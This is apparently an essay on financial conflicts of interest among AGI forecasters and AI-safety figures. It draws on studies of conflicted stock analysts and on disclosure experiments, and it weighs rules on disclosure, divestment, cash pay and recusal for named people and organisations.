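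Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's agreement supports Coxon's account more strongly than the lost shares do, because it comes from a second person with inside knowledge.

An honest forecast of whether AI could kill everyone by 2030 can still be wrong. Coxon's experience training models may help him judge how fast they are improving, but it is less useful for predicting how governments will respond or whether researchers will find a way to control more capable systems.

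Even if everyone is honest, selection can also distort what outsiders hear. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 90 put it at 20%, and 10 put it at 60%. The average estimate is about 7%. If only the last ten resign and speak publicly, outsiders will hear that insiders put the chance at 60%. Those ten may be right, but their willingness to resign does not show that they judged the danger better than the other 990.

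The people who stay are also a biased sample, because they have equity and the most worried of their colleagues have left. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published interviews in 2026 in which most of the speakers were former employees. Zvi attributes this to pressure on current staff to keep quiet. An anonymous survey of everyone at a laboratory would be better evidence of what insiders believe than either group's public statements.

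A person who expects to make a sacrifice for a belief has a reason to examine it carefully first. Afterward, he may find it harder to admit that he was wrong, because the sacrifice would then have been for nothing. Kokotajlo and Coxon have both admitted doubts about whether their decisions were worthwhile, which is a good sign. Neither has had to admit that the danger was much smaller than he thought, which would be a harder test.

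Observers can begin to check the forecasts at the end of 2027. Coxon told AFP that AI research done by AI could produce "potentially highly dangerous, highly advanced AI systems" by then. His forecast will be hard to score because "potentially" is compatible with almost any outcome and he gave no probability. Kokotajlo's expectation of an intelligence explosion in 2027 is easier to check.

Zvi warns against treating one missed date as proof that a forecaster was foolish. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, the event should come later than her median date about half the time. If she revises her forecast often, the event will usually come later than her earliest median, which critics tend to quote. It would still be fair for Kokotajlo to lose some credibility if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, and more if he had been very confident. The loss should be the same whether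 a forecaster risked most of his family's wealth or nothing.

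## What studies of financial analysts and advisers show about conflicts and disclosure

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, so it is hard to tell whether forecasters with money at stake make larger errors than others. Financial analysts are easier to study because they publish thousands of forecasts and recommendations, which researchers can check against later share prices. Economists have compared analysts who had a conflict of interest with analysts who did not, and psychologists have tested whether telling people about their adviser's conflict helps them.

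### Analysts whose banks sold the shares

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and an investment bank called the lead underwriter sets the price and finds buyers. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. In the 1990s, analysts who helped to win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. An internal Morgan Stanley memo described a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients". But analysts also had a reason to be accurate, because their pay depended partly on how professional investors ranked them in a yearly poll.

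*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 American IPOs from 1990 and 1991. It found 214 new "buy" recommendations in the year after the offerings, 112 from the lead underwriters' analysts and 102 from analysts at other banks. The table gives the average return on the recommended shares, minus the return on companies of similar size.

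| Period | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client most wants help. Investors seem to have been somewhat warier of these recommendations, though the difference in three-day returns could be due to chance. They were not wary enough, because over the next year the underwriters' picks did 18 percentage points worse than other analysts' picks. The gap was still about 15 points after adjusting for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation.

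Recommendations from the underwriters' analysts performed worse than those from outside analysts, even though underwriters inspect a company closely before they sell its shares and their analysts should therefore know more about it. This suggests that the conflict of interest outweighed the extra knowledge.

To check whether some banks simply had bad analysts, Michaely and Womack compared the IPOs that each of 14 large banks had both recommended and underwritten with those it had only recommended. For 12 of the banks, the IPOs they had not underwritten did better. The banks were evidently able to judge new companies, but did so less well when the company was a client.

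The exact size of the gap is less certain than its direction. All the companies went public within two years of each other, and shares in the same industry tend to rise and fall together, but the statistical tests treat each recommendation as independent.

### Which judgements the conflict affected

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied a sample of 2,400 offerings between 1989 and 1994 in which companies that were already listed sold more shares. They paired each forecast or recommendation from a lead underwriter's analyst with one for the same company from an analyst whose bank had no underwriting relationship with it. Paired earnings forecasts and recommendations had to be within 60 days of each other.

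| Judgement | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% | 775 |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% | 745 |
| Yearly earnings growth over five years | 21.29% | 20.73% | 467 |
| Recommendation (1 is "strong buy", 5 is "strong sell") | 1.74 | 2.10 | 436 |

The conflict made no clear difference to the earnings forecasts, which anyone could check within a year or two, but it made a large difference to the recommendations. Underwriters' analysts rated 80% of the companies "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 61% for unaffiliated analysts. A recommendation often comes without a date or target price, so an analyst whose advice turns out badly can say that investors should have waited longer.

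Lin and McNichols suggest that exaggeration may do an analyst less harm when it is harder to detect. This would be worrying for AGI forecasts, which are harder to check than almost anything an analyst writes. But the study's closest equivalent to an AGI timeline is the five-year growth forecast, which differed by only about half a percentage point between analysts with and without the conflict. The conflict mostly affected analysts' investment recommendations.

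The study also shows that an outsider can easily mistake selection for bias. Dechow and colleagues had earlier found a gap of four percentage points in growth forecasts, but they did not compare analysts covering the same companies. Lin and McNichols found a smaller gap. They think the difference arises because underwriters' analysts are more likely to cover small companies, which tend to grow faster. If they are right, most of the apparent bias in the earlier study came from which companies the analysts chose to cover.

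### Sincere optimism and strategic optimism

Neither study could measure what analysts privately thought. Analysts may have recommended shares they knew were poor in order to please a client, but the same pattern of biased recommendations could arise if they believed their recommendations.

Companies may choose the bank whose analyst already thinks most highly of them. That analyst is then likely to be too optimistic, although nobody has influenced her. Similarly, people who already expect AGI to arrive soon end up owning AI shares.

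An analyst may also become attached to a company while preparing its offering. Michaely and Womack compare such analysts to parents who think their own children are special. An analyst who has told clients that a share was worth $18 may see it as a bargain at $14.

In a poll, 31 investment professionals were sent a description of the results and asked whether strategic behaviour or honest optimism by the bank that won the business was the more convincing explanation. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose strategic behaviour and three chose honest optimism. Even among the 13 who worked at investment banks, ten chose strategic behaviour.

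The poll is weak evidence because it measures what professionals suspect about one another. Also, neither of its answers covered the possibility that pay gradually shapes what an analyst sincerely believes, which is what critics of AGI forecasters with investments often fear.

Investors' reactions provide better evidence. A company's share price fell by about 0.7% over three days, relative to similar companies, when an unaffiliated analyst gave it a supposedly neutral "hold" rating, and by about 2.8% when the rating came from an analyst at the lead underwriter of its share offering. Investors had apparently learned that underwriters' analysts wrote "hold" when they meant "sell". In the first year after the offering, investors reacted about equally to "buy" ratings from both groups. Lin and McNichols argue that if underwriters' analysts were just sincerely optimistic, investors would have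 discounted all their ratings. The pattern instead suggests that the analysts deliberately avoided "sell" ratings to protect the bank's relationship with its client.

The gap between the two groups was about half a rating category in the year before an offering and the six months after it, when the bank had the most to gain, but only about a fifth of a category three years before or after. Analysts deliberately flattering companies would produce this pattern, but so would companies choosing a bank when its analyst happened to like them most.

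The studies therefore give good reason to think that some analysts deliberately biased their advice, but they do not show that most did. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research suggesting that conflicts of interest more often distort judgement unintentionally. Cain writes that most people imagine a conflicted adviser as someone who knowingly misleads them. They may then trust an adviser who seems honest, and fail to allow for a bias the adviser has not noticed.

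### When advice from an interested person is still useful

Biased advice can still contain information. Lin and McNichols measured returns from the second day after each recommendation until the analyst changed it or stopped covering the company, for up to 250 trading days. Investors who followed the underwriters' analysts did no worse than those who followed unaffiliated ones. In the second year after an offering, prices rose more when an underwriter's analyst issued a "strong buy" (about 2.2%, compared with 0.8%), which may mean that investors thought the analyst had useful information.

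The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result differs from the poor returns that Michaely and Womack found. Michaely and Womack followed newly listed companies for a year or more, even if the analyst later changed her recommendation. Underwriters' analysts and other analysts also often recommended different companies, so the result includes any harm from recommending the wrong ones. Lin and McNichols compared ratings of established companies, which investors could already learn about from other sources. Underwriters' analysts may do the most damage when a company is new and investors have little other information about it.

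*Conflict or Credibility* goes further, arguing that these conflicts benefited the market. American law makes it risky for a company to tell investors good news about its prospects during an offering, because investors can sue if the news turns out to be wrong. The paper argues that a favourable report from the underwriter's analyst was a credible way to convey this news, and that banks which offered such research were committing themselves to seek a higher price for the company's shares. The argument is theoretical and hard to reconcile with the losses of investors who followed underwriters' advice on the IPOs of 1990 and 1991.

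Cain describes an older model, by the economists Crawford and Sobel, of why advice from someone with a stake in the outcome can be useful but not fully reliable. In the model, both sides know the adviser's incentives, and the listener relies more on the advice the more closely their interests match. For example, an Anthropic employee who owns shares may know from unpublished tests that a new model is much better than the last, and a reader would want to hear it. But she would have a financial reason to say something similar if the model were only slightly better.

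### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's interest can discount the advice. Cain points out that this works only if they can judge how much the interest has distorted the advice and correct for it, and if the disclosure does no harm of its own.

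Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by having people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the estimators guessed high. Only some estimators learned how their adviser was paid.

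Advisers who disclosed their conflict gave more biased advice, and estimators who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure can therefore leave people worse off than if nobody had warned them.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make an estimate less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jar contains $20, and an estimator who would have guessed $20 by herself hears her adviser suggest $24. If she doesn't know about the conflict, she moves halfway towards his figure and guesses $22. If she knows about it, she might move only a third of the way, to $21.33, so disclosure helps her. But if the adviser expects her to discount his advice and suggests $29 instead, moving a third of the way takes her to $23, a larger error than she would have made without disclosure.

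Psychologists give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic: advisers expect clients to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to compensate. The other is that advisers feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, an effect known as moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

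People discount advice from conflicted advisers too little, partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which Russo and Shoemaker asked people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treat the result as a year, and say whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. The participants then guessed the actual year, 451. Their guesses depended strongly on their phone numbers, even though these were obviously irrelevant. A reader who has seen a forecast of AGI in 2028 may have similar trouble setting it aside after learning that the forecaster owns AI shares.

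Disclosure can also increase trust. According to research that Cain cites, investors find managers who volunteer bad news about future earnings more credible, at least for a while. Patients readily accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few think their own doctor is affected. Someone who learns that an adviser will profit from a particular choice may also feel pressure to choose it, because refusing now looks like denying the adviser a reward.

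### Evidence that disclosure can work

Other experiments have been more encouraging. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses studies suggesting that disclosure does less harm when advisers face penalties, when professional norms restrain them, or when people get feedback on whether the advice was good. Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply widely, arguing that disclosure works best in the laboratory when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped to run the coin-jar experiment, so he has a professional interest in its conclusions, but the objection is reasonable because people outside a laboratory rarely know whether an adviser is lying, mistaken or right.

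The stakes are higher in medicine, where some laws require drug companies to reveal their payments to doctors. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises several studies of these laws, and their results are mixed. Guo and Sriram found that after Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for cheap generic drugs as well as branded ones, so doctors may not have been just correcting for the influence of the companies that paid them.

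A 2012 federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments to doctors, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues found a similar split in states that published the payments. Doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more received more. Publicity may have discouraged doctors for whom the money was not worth the embarrassment, while having little effect on those with the largest conflicts.

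These laws can change doctors' behaviour even if patients never read the disclosures, because doctors know that somebody might. A forecaster who must publish her holdings might likewise decide to own less, whatever her readers do with the information. The coin-jar experiment, by contrast, mainly tested whether disclosure helps the person who receives the advice.

Disclosure also depends on people complying. Cain cites a survey in which researchers disclosed fewer than 1% of their conflicts of interest in scientific articles. In his own research, some advisers deliberately avoided the technical conditions that would have required disclosure, even when this left them worse off.

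### How far this applies to AGI forecasters

The bank analysts had a different financial interest from most people in the AGI debate. They earned bonuses for pleasing clients and did not necessarily lose money when the shares they praised did badly. A manager with nearly all his wealth in his own fund, like Aschenbrenner, has a stronger reason to be right, at least about what happens before he sells.

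Underwriting relationships affected analysts' recommendations more than their forecasts, so critics who concentrate on AGI forecasters' timelines may be overlooking a larger effect on their policy and investment advice. Claims that a certain law would do more harm than good, or that now is a good time to invest, resemble a "buy" rating more than an earnings forecast, because they have no agreed date or measure of success and listeners act on them. A shareholder could give nearly the same timeline as anyone else and still give policy advice that favours his interests. However, a five-year growth forecast refers to a defined quantity, and a forecast of AGI often does not. Someone whose predicted date has passed can say that he meant a different level of ability, so the limits that kept analysts' growth forecasts close together may be weaker for AGI timelines.

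Researchers could adapt the comparison that Michaely and Womack made within each bank by asking forecasters to predict many near-term results, such as the revenue of several AI companies, and recording which companies each person held shares in. A forecaster who was consistently too optimistic about her own holdings, but not about other companies, would show much the same pattern as the 12 banks. The test would probably underestimate the bias, because owning shares in one AI company usually gives a person some interest in the rest of the industry. It would also need far more predictions than a few well-known people with one AGI timeline each could provide. Even with Michaely and Womack's 214 recommendations, the difference in investors' immediate reactions was too small to rule out chance.

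Readers of AGI forecasts are in a worse position than the investors in these studies. Professional investors saw "hold" ratings constantly and could watch what happened to the shares, so they learned what analysts meant by the word. Nobody has had the chance to learn how many years to add to a shareholder's timeline. If Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence in 2028, a reader who knows that he owns Anthropic shares still can't tell whether to change that to 2029, to 2040 or not at all.

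Looking for a forecaster without a financial interest may be more useful than trying to correct for that interest. In the IPO study, shares that analysts at other banks recommended did well over two years whether or not the underwriter also recommended them, so the underwriter's recommendation added almost no information about long-term returns. In AI, people who are both independent and well informed are hard to find because many experts own shares in laboratories, work for them, or depend on donors who do either.

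The disclosure experiments are also a reason to be cautious about forecasters who are open about their interests. Readers may trust Carlsmith's later estimates more because he was so open about his Anthropic equity, even though disclosing the equity does not remove the conflict.

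## Proposed rules on disclosure, divestment and recusal

Some members of the AI-risk community want rules that go beyond disclosure. They have proposed the sale of AI shares, cash pay for safety staff at AI companies, and limits on what forecasters may do after leaving a research institute.

### Limits on what forecasters do next

Leong wants forecasting institutes to keep hiring people with varied opinions about AI, but not those who would use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom in an acceleratory way". His main remedy is careful hiring, because people keep the skills and standing they gain from a job after they leave it. He thinks an employer should ask whether it wants a candidate to have that influence. He might hire someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if their views were the opposite of his.

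When another forum user objected that people with varied opinions could not share a view of which jobs are ethical, he replied with an answer written by ChatGPT, which he fully endorsed. Under this proposal, institutes would accept any opinion about timelines or danger but set clear expectations about conduct, through social norms and possibly contracts, much as journalists with different politics all refuse bribes from the people they cover. The answer included two caveats, that such contracts might be unenforceable and that mostly people who already feared AI might be willing to accept the terms.

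The other user called these "onerous and probably illegal contracts" and asked who would sign one. The legal objection is sound in California, where Mechanize is based, because the state voids almost any contract that stops a person from taking part in a lawful business. A clause forbidding Epoch's staff to found a startup would probably have been unenforceable there, though confidentiality agreements are generally lawful.

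The same user thought a social norm would fail too. Much of the community already disapproved of AI startups, and that did not stop Mechanize's founders. A norm strong enough to stop them would also put off anyone who disagreed with it, leaving an institute with forecasters who think alike. Someone else pointed out that such a norm need not narrow the range of timelines, because some people expect AGI to take decades and still oppose speeding it up. But the institute would lose people like Barnett, who thinks faster AI will do more good than harm, so the norm would probably harm its estimates of AI's dangers more than its timelines.

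An Epoch employee called the proposal "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". Leong replied that everyone should listen to the best forecasters whatever their opinions, and that he was only discussing whom donors should fund. That distinction is fair, but forecasters who can't get donor funding may not produce many forecasts.

Another critic asked what the rule would forbid. Doctors must keep particular facts about their patients private, but Leong seemed to want a much broader rule, that people should not use what they learn from others against the interests of those they learned it from. Under such a rule, OpenAI employees who resigned over safety could use their experience only in ways OpenAI approved of. Kokotajlo's and Coxon's warnings rely on such experience, so the AI-risk community would lose some of its best witnesses. Leong said he did not know what the rules should be and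 wanted to start a discussion.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Institute staff could promise not to use specific confidential information, such as a laboratory's unpublished results, in their own businesses. People could then speak freely to forecasters. But the promise probably would not have stopped Mechanize, since nobody has shown that its founders used anything confidential.

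### Paying safety staff in cash

A reader who questioned Carlsmith about his Anthropic equity called declining it "one of the most basic precautions" for someone evaluating Claude's character. Carlsmith replied by listing several possible policies. AI companies could stop giving equity to anyone, pay only their safety staff in cash at the same overall level as other employees, or pay safety staff less. They could also leave pay unchanged while colleagues came to expect safety staff to decline equity.

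The last two would mean a large pay cut, because equity makes up much of the pay at these companies. Carlsmith worried that safety jobs would then lose strong researchers who have some interest in safety but also care about money. He thought there were probably many of them.

Keeping pay equal is hard because a grant of shares can be worth far more or less by the time the employee sells it. Suppose that in March 2025 Anthropic had offered one researcher $200,000 in shares and another $200,000 in cash. The company's value rose about 24-fold by the time it listed, so the shares would have been worth about $4.8 million before dilution. If the company had failed, the researcher with cash would have been better off. In a boom, though, safety teams that paid in cash would struggle to compete with teams that offered shares.

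Paying employees in cash instead of shares would remove the worst part of the problem. An employee with shares may lose years of accumulated wealth if she concludes that a model is unsafe to release, while an employee paid in cash risks only her future pay. Carlsmith noted that fear of losing a salary can also keep people quiet.

Some participants thought the rule should depend on a person's role. One cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about an ordinary employee doing so, because the public might one day need to trust Carlsmith's judgement. A role-based rule also fits the argument that colleagues take a warning more seriously from someone who would share the cost of heeding it. An engineer who argues for caution inside a company could keep her shares, while the people who sign its public safety assessments would hold none.

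### Selling AI shares

Some critics want everyone who works on or funds AI safety to sell their shares in AI companies. One wrote that when safety donors own AI shares, "it not only looks bad, but it is bad", and compared them to climate donors who invest in oil companies. He objected even to putting the shares in a charitable fund, because the donor would still want AI companies to prosper.

Another participant thought selling would cost too much. He assumed that AI companies made up 5% of the stock market and could grow to more than half of it if AI transformed the economy. If AI companies went from $5 to $50 of a market worth $100, each dollar invested in them would become $10, and each dollar invested in other companies would become about 53 cents. A donor who had sold all her AI shares and bought the rest of the market would then have about 95% less to give away than one who had held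 only AI shares. He was uneasy about the conflict of interest but did not think avoiding it justified a loss that large.

The answer depends heavily on AI's assumed starting share of the market. Another commenter estimated that seven large technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, made up about 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If AI companies grew from 30% to half of the market, the seller would have about 57% less than the donor who owned only AI shares. That is still a large cost, but a donor might accept it to be able to support strict regulation without hesitation.

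These figures also show how hard it is to own no stake in AI. The critic who called for divestment would allow funds that track the whole market, because these funds hold less AI stock if AI companies do badly. Someone replied that such funds are far from neutral and that a neutral investor might need to short AI companies. Requiring forecasters to do so would be risky, because one who shorted too much would profit from persuading people that AGI was far away.

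Tallinn has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety" and said he was open to improving it. A critic warned him that investing in a company can look like endorsing it and can make speaking out against it socially harder. Tallinn still signed the 2023 call for a pause, although that letter did not single out Anthropic.

When a reader asked Karnofsky whether he would try to sell his family's Anthropic equity, he said his wife had no immediate plan to sell it all. He wrote that the decision was hers and that her shares carried voting rights that could affect how the company was run. He also thought a sale would make little difference, because he "could still not claim impartiality" while married to Anthropic's president. Even so, a sale could remove a financial interest of several billion dollars. His point about voting rights is stronger, since a sale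 might pass the votes to investors who cared less about safety.

Karnofsky added that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the equity's value if it had any effect. Outsiders can check the second claim only by examining each of his proposals.

### Rules that organisations have for their own staff

Several organisations that write about AI, fund work on it or test it already restrict their employees' investments. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), staff at the online publication about AI may not own individual shares in companies it covers, bet on those shares' movements or own AI-related funds, though they may own broader index funds. Freelance reporters must tell their editor about conflicts of interest, and the editor decides whether to tell readers.

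At Coefficient Giving, which funds both Transformer and Epoch, staff may own individual shares but may not trade in companies on a restricted list. The trading ban could prevent an employee from selling shares she already owned when the company went on the list. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also covers bets on prediction markets, where a grantmaker might profit from knowing about a project before the public does.

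A Transformer reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not directly cover that company, but may write about its competitors if the article discloses the marriage. Transformer does not disclose friendships. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to list close friends, former employers and mentors whose interests might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers can then recommend telling the other people who approve the grant about the relationship, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the employee from the decision.

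This partly answers the critic who thought friendships with Anthropic's leaders made the funder untrustworthy. But outsiders cannot see the lists, so they cannot tell how often a friendship has kept someone out of a decision. And if nearly all the senior people have friends at Anthropic, there may be no independent colleague to take over the decision.

Organisations that test AI models have to decide whether to accept money from the companies they test and what their staff may own. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research charges companies a market price, refuses payment that depends on the result, and removes employees from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, though they give it extensive free access to their models. It promises to reduce conflicts where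 it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies.

Each approach leaves an incentive in place. Apollo has a reason to keep its customers happy, and METR has a reason to keep its donors interested in AI risk. METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, which has probably cost it a lot of money since Anthropic's listing. The rule does not cover people who only invest in those companies.

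The Brookings Institution, a large American think tank, requires employees to get written approval before they hold a material financial interest in an organisation that funds their own work, supplies Brookings or otherwise presents a conflict (*Conflict of Interest Policy*, 2025). This lets managers treat a small, long-held stake differently from a large new one, but outsiders have to trust the managers' judgement.

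Epoch AI takes a different precaution: according to its *Funders*, it does not lobby or recommend policies, though it may describe a policy's effects, such as how many developers a regulation would affect. Conflicts of interest distorted bank analysts' recommendations much more than their earnings forecasts, so avoiding recommendations may protect Epoch's readers better than it first appears to. The rule does not cover what Epoch's staff say in their own names, and the institute still accepts money from AI investors, including $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025.

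### Rules for medical authors and securities analysts

Medicine and finance have had detailed disclosure rules for longer. Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list who paid for the research and, for the previous three years, any related grants, consulting fees, patents, board positions and shares. They name each company but don't have to say how much their shares are worth, so readers cannot tell a small holding from a large one. Editors rely on authors to report everything.

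The form applies to people who submit articles to those journals. Most AGI forecasts appear in essays, blogs, podcasts and letters to investors, where no editor can require the author to fill in a form before publication.

In the United States, two sets of rules govern analysts at brokerage firms, whose biased recommendations economists have studied. One is Regulation AC, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003. It requires analysts to certify in each research report that it accurately reflects their personal views, and to state whether any of their pay was related to the specific recommendations. If it was, they must give the source, amount and purpose of the payment.

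Regulation AC, which requires analysts to certify that their reports reflect their own views, is aimed at analysts who recommend shares they privately think are poor. It does little about a financial interest that has changed what an analyst believes, because she can still sign the certificate honestly, as Aschenbrenner almost certainly could for his AGI timeline.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms, goes further in its Rule 2241. Analysts must disclose whether they or anyone in their household has a financial interest in a company they write about, including options and short positions. Firms may not pay analysts for particular investment-banking deals. Analysts may not trade against their own latest recommendations, for instance by selling a share they are telling clients to buy.

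An earlier version of the rule banned analysts from trading a company's shares from 30 days before they published a report on it until five days after. Rule 2241 replaced the fixed period with a general ban on analysts profiting from their knowledge of a report's contents before its intended readers have had time to act on it.

Neither set of rules generally covers an essay by a fund manager, because both apply to brokerage firms and the people who work for them. Hedge fund managers are investment advisers, whom American law treats separately. The rules also define a research report as an analysis of securities that gives readers enough information to make an investment decision. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay was mainly about technology and national security. His 2026 letter was closer to a research report because it discussed individual companies in detail, but his fund isn't a brokerage firm.

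Fund managers have to obey general laws against fraud and market manipulation. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against an adviser that had bought shares, recommended them to its clients and sold them when the price rose, without telling the clients about its own trades. But the ruling concerned an adviser's duty to its own clients, and most readers of a fund manager's AGI essay are not the manager's clients.

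Congress could extend the analyst rules to anyone who manages money and publishes forecasts, but that might violate the constitutional right to free speech. In 1985 the Supreme Court decided that publishers of impersonal financial newsletters did not have to register as investment advisers, so it did not have to decide the constitutional question. Voluntary disclosure is more likely for now.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

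Karnofsky has said that he regularly opens meetings by disclosing his marriage if he is unsure whether people know about it. That is a good habit, but his standard wording gives no amounts or dates. A fuller statement, here for an invented forecaster, could still be short:

> The author owns shares in one AI laboratory and options on two chipmakers, which together make up between a quarter and half of her wealth. She also receives 20% of the profits of a fund that invests mainly in AI companies. She first published a forecast of AGI by 2032 in June 2023 and first bought AI shares in March 2025. Her husband works for another AI laboratory and holds unvested shares in it. Neither she nor the fund will trade in any company named here until ten days after publication. She would probably gain if investors came to expect AGI sooner, and lose if governments limited the training of new models.

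The share of a forecaster's wealth that she has in an investment is more informative than the dollar amount, since $1 million may be most of what an engineer owns but a tiny fraction of Moskovitz's wealth. Giving the share as a range also protects some of her privacy. MIT (2017) counts stock options and warrants (rights to buy a company's shares at a set price) as equity in its rules for researchers. AGI forecasters should do the same, because many AI employees hold options and funds like Aschenbrenner's use them heavily.

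This forecaster already expected AGI by 2032 almost two years before she bought any shares, so the shares probably did not cause her original view.

The last sentence of the statement covers advice as well as forecasts. Readers can easily overlook that someone who owns AI shares has a financial interest in what governments do, especially if she also warns about the dangers of AI.

Ordinary readers would probably still make too little allowance for the forecaster's financial interest, as people did in the disclosure experiments. Her disclosure statement would be more useful to journalists and rival forecasters, who could compare her later forecasts with her holdings. The main practical weakness is that nobody would check the statement, and 13F filings omit so much that a false one could go unnoticed for years.

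### Four rules applied to four cases

The table shows what each of four rules would have revealed or prevented if it had applied from the start. The trading ban covers a short period before and after publication. Recusal means staying out of decisions and advice that affect the holding.

| | Disclosure | Trading ban | Divestment | Recusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The size of his Anthropic stake, his short positions and whether he still owned SharonAI when his letter leaked | Any quick sale into the price rise after the letter; there is no evidence of one | He would have had to close the fund or stop publishing | His advice on regulation and on competition with China |
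| Mechanize's founders | The size of their stakes, and when they began planning the company | Almost nothing, because outsiders could not easily buy or sell the shares | They could not have owned the company | Besiroglu's and Erdil's work at Epoch on anything close to Mechanize's business |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's role in FrontierMath before mathematicians agreed to help, and which AI shares Epoch and its staff own | Any trading by Epoch or its staff before it published a model's score; there is no evidence of any | Epoch's gain when AI shares rise, but not its contracts with AI companies | Tests of a laboratory's models by staff who own its shares |
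| Karnofsky | The rough size of his family's stake; he had already disclosed the marriage | Very little, since the shares had no public market until November 2026 | Most of his financial interest, but not his marriage | Grants that affected Anthropic or its competitors |

Disclosure would have made the clearest difference in the FrontierMath case, because the mathematicians could have used it to decide whether to take part. They could have done this without estimating how far the money had biased anyone's judgement, which people in the experiments found hard. Aschenbrenner's readers knew about the fund from the first day, so more detail would have helped specialists more than the public.

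A trading ban is fair and imposes little burden, but it targets short-term profits. It could stop a manager from publishing a letter on Monday and selling on Tuesday. A ban of a few weeks would barely affect Aschenbrenner's largest interest, which is in Anthropic's value over several years. The ban would suit Epoch's staff better, because a surprising benchmark score might move a listed AI company's share price on the day they publish it.

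Divestment would have the largest effect but would often be impossible. Nobody can found a company and own none of it, so in Mechanize's case the rule would in effect ban forecasters from starting AI companies, and it would face all the objections to Leong's proposal. Divestment makes most sense for people with public authority, like Hogarth, who can leave the job if they would rather keep the shares. Epoch could also sell its AI shares and continue all its work, though it would lose the hedge they provide.

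Recusal works when someone else can make the decision. Karnofsky took a partial step towards recusal when he left Open Philanthropy for a role without authority over grants. He said one reason was confusion about his part in its funding decisions, and he also mentioned his marriage. Recusal could not work in his present job on Anthropic's safety policy, because nearly everyone else there also has an interest in the company.

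For a writer with no official position, recusal means not commenting on some subjects. Aschenbrenner could have followed Epoch's example by publishing his forecasts and leaving policy advice to others. Readers would have had less reason to suspect his motives, but would have lost his early warnings about poor security at AI laboratories.
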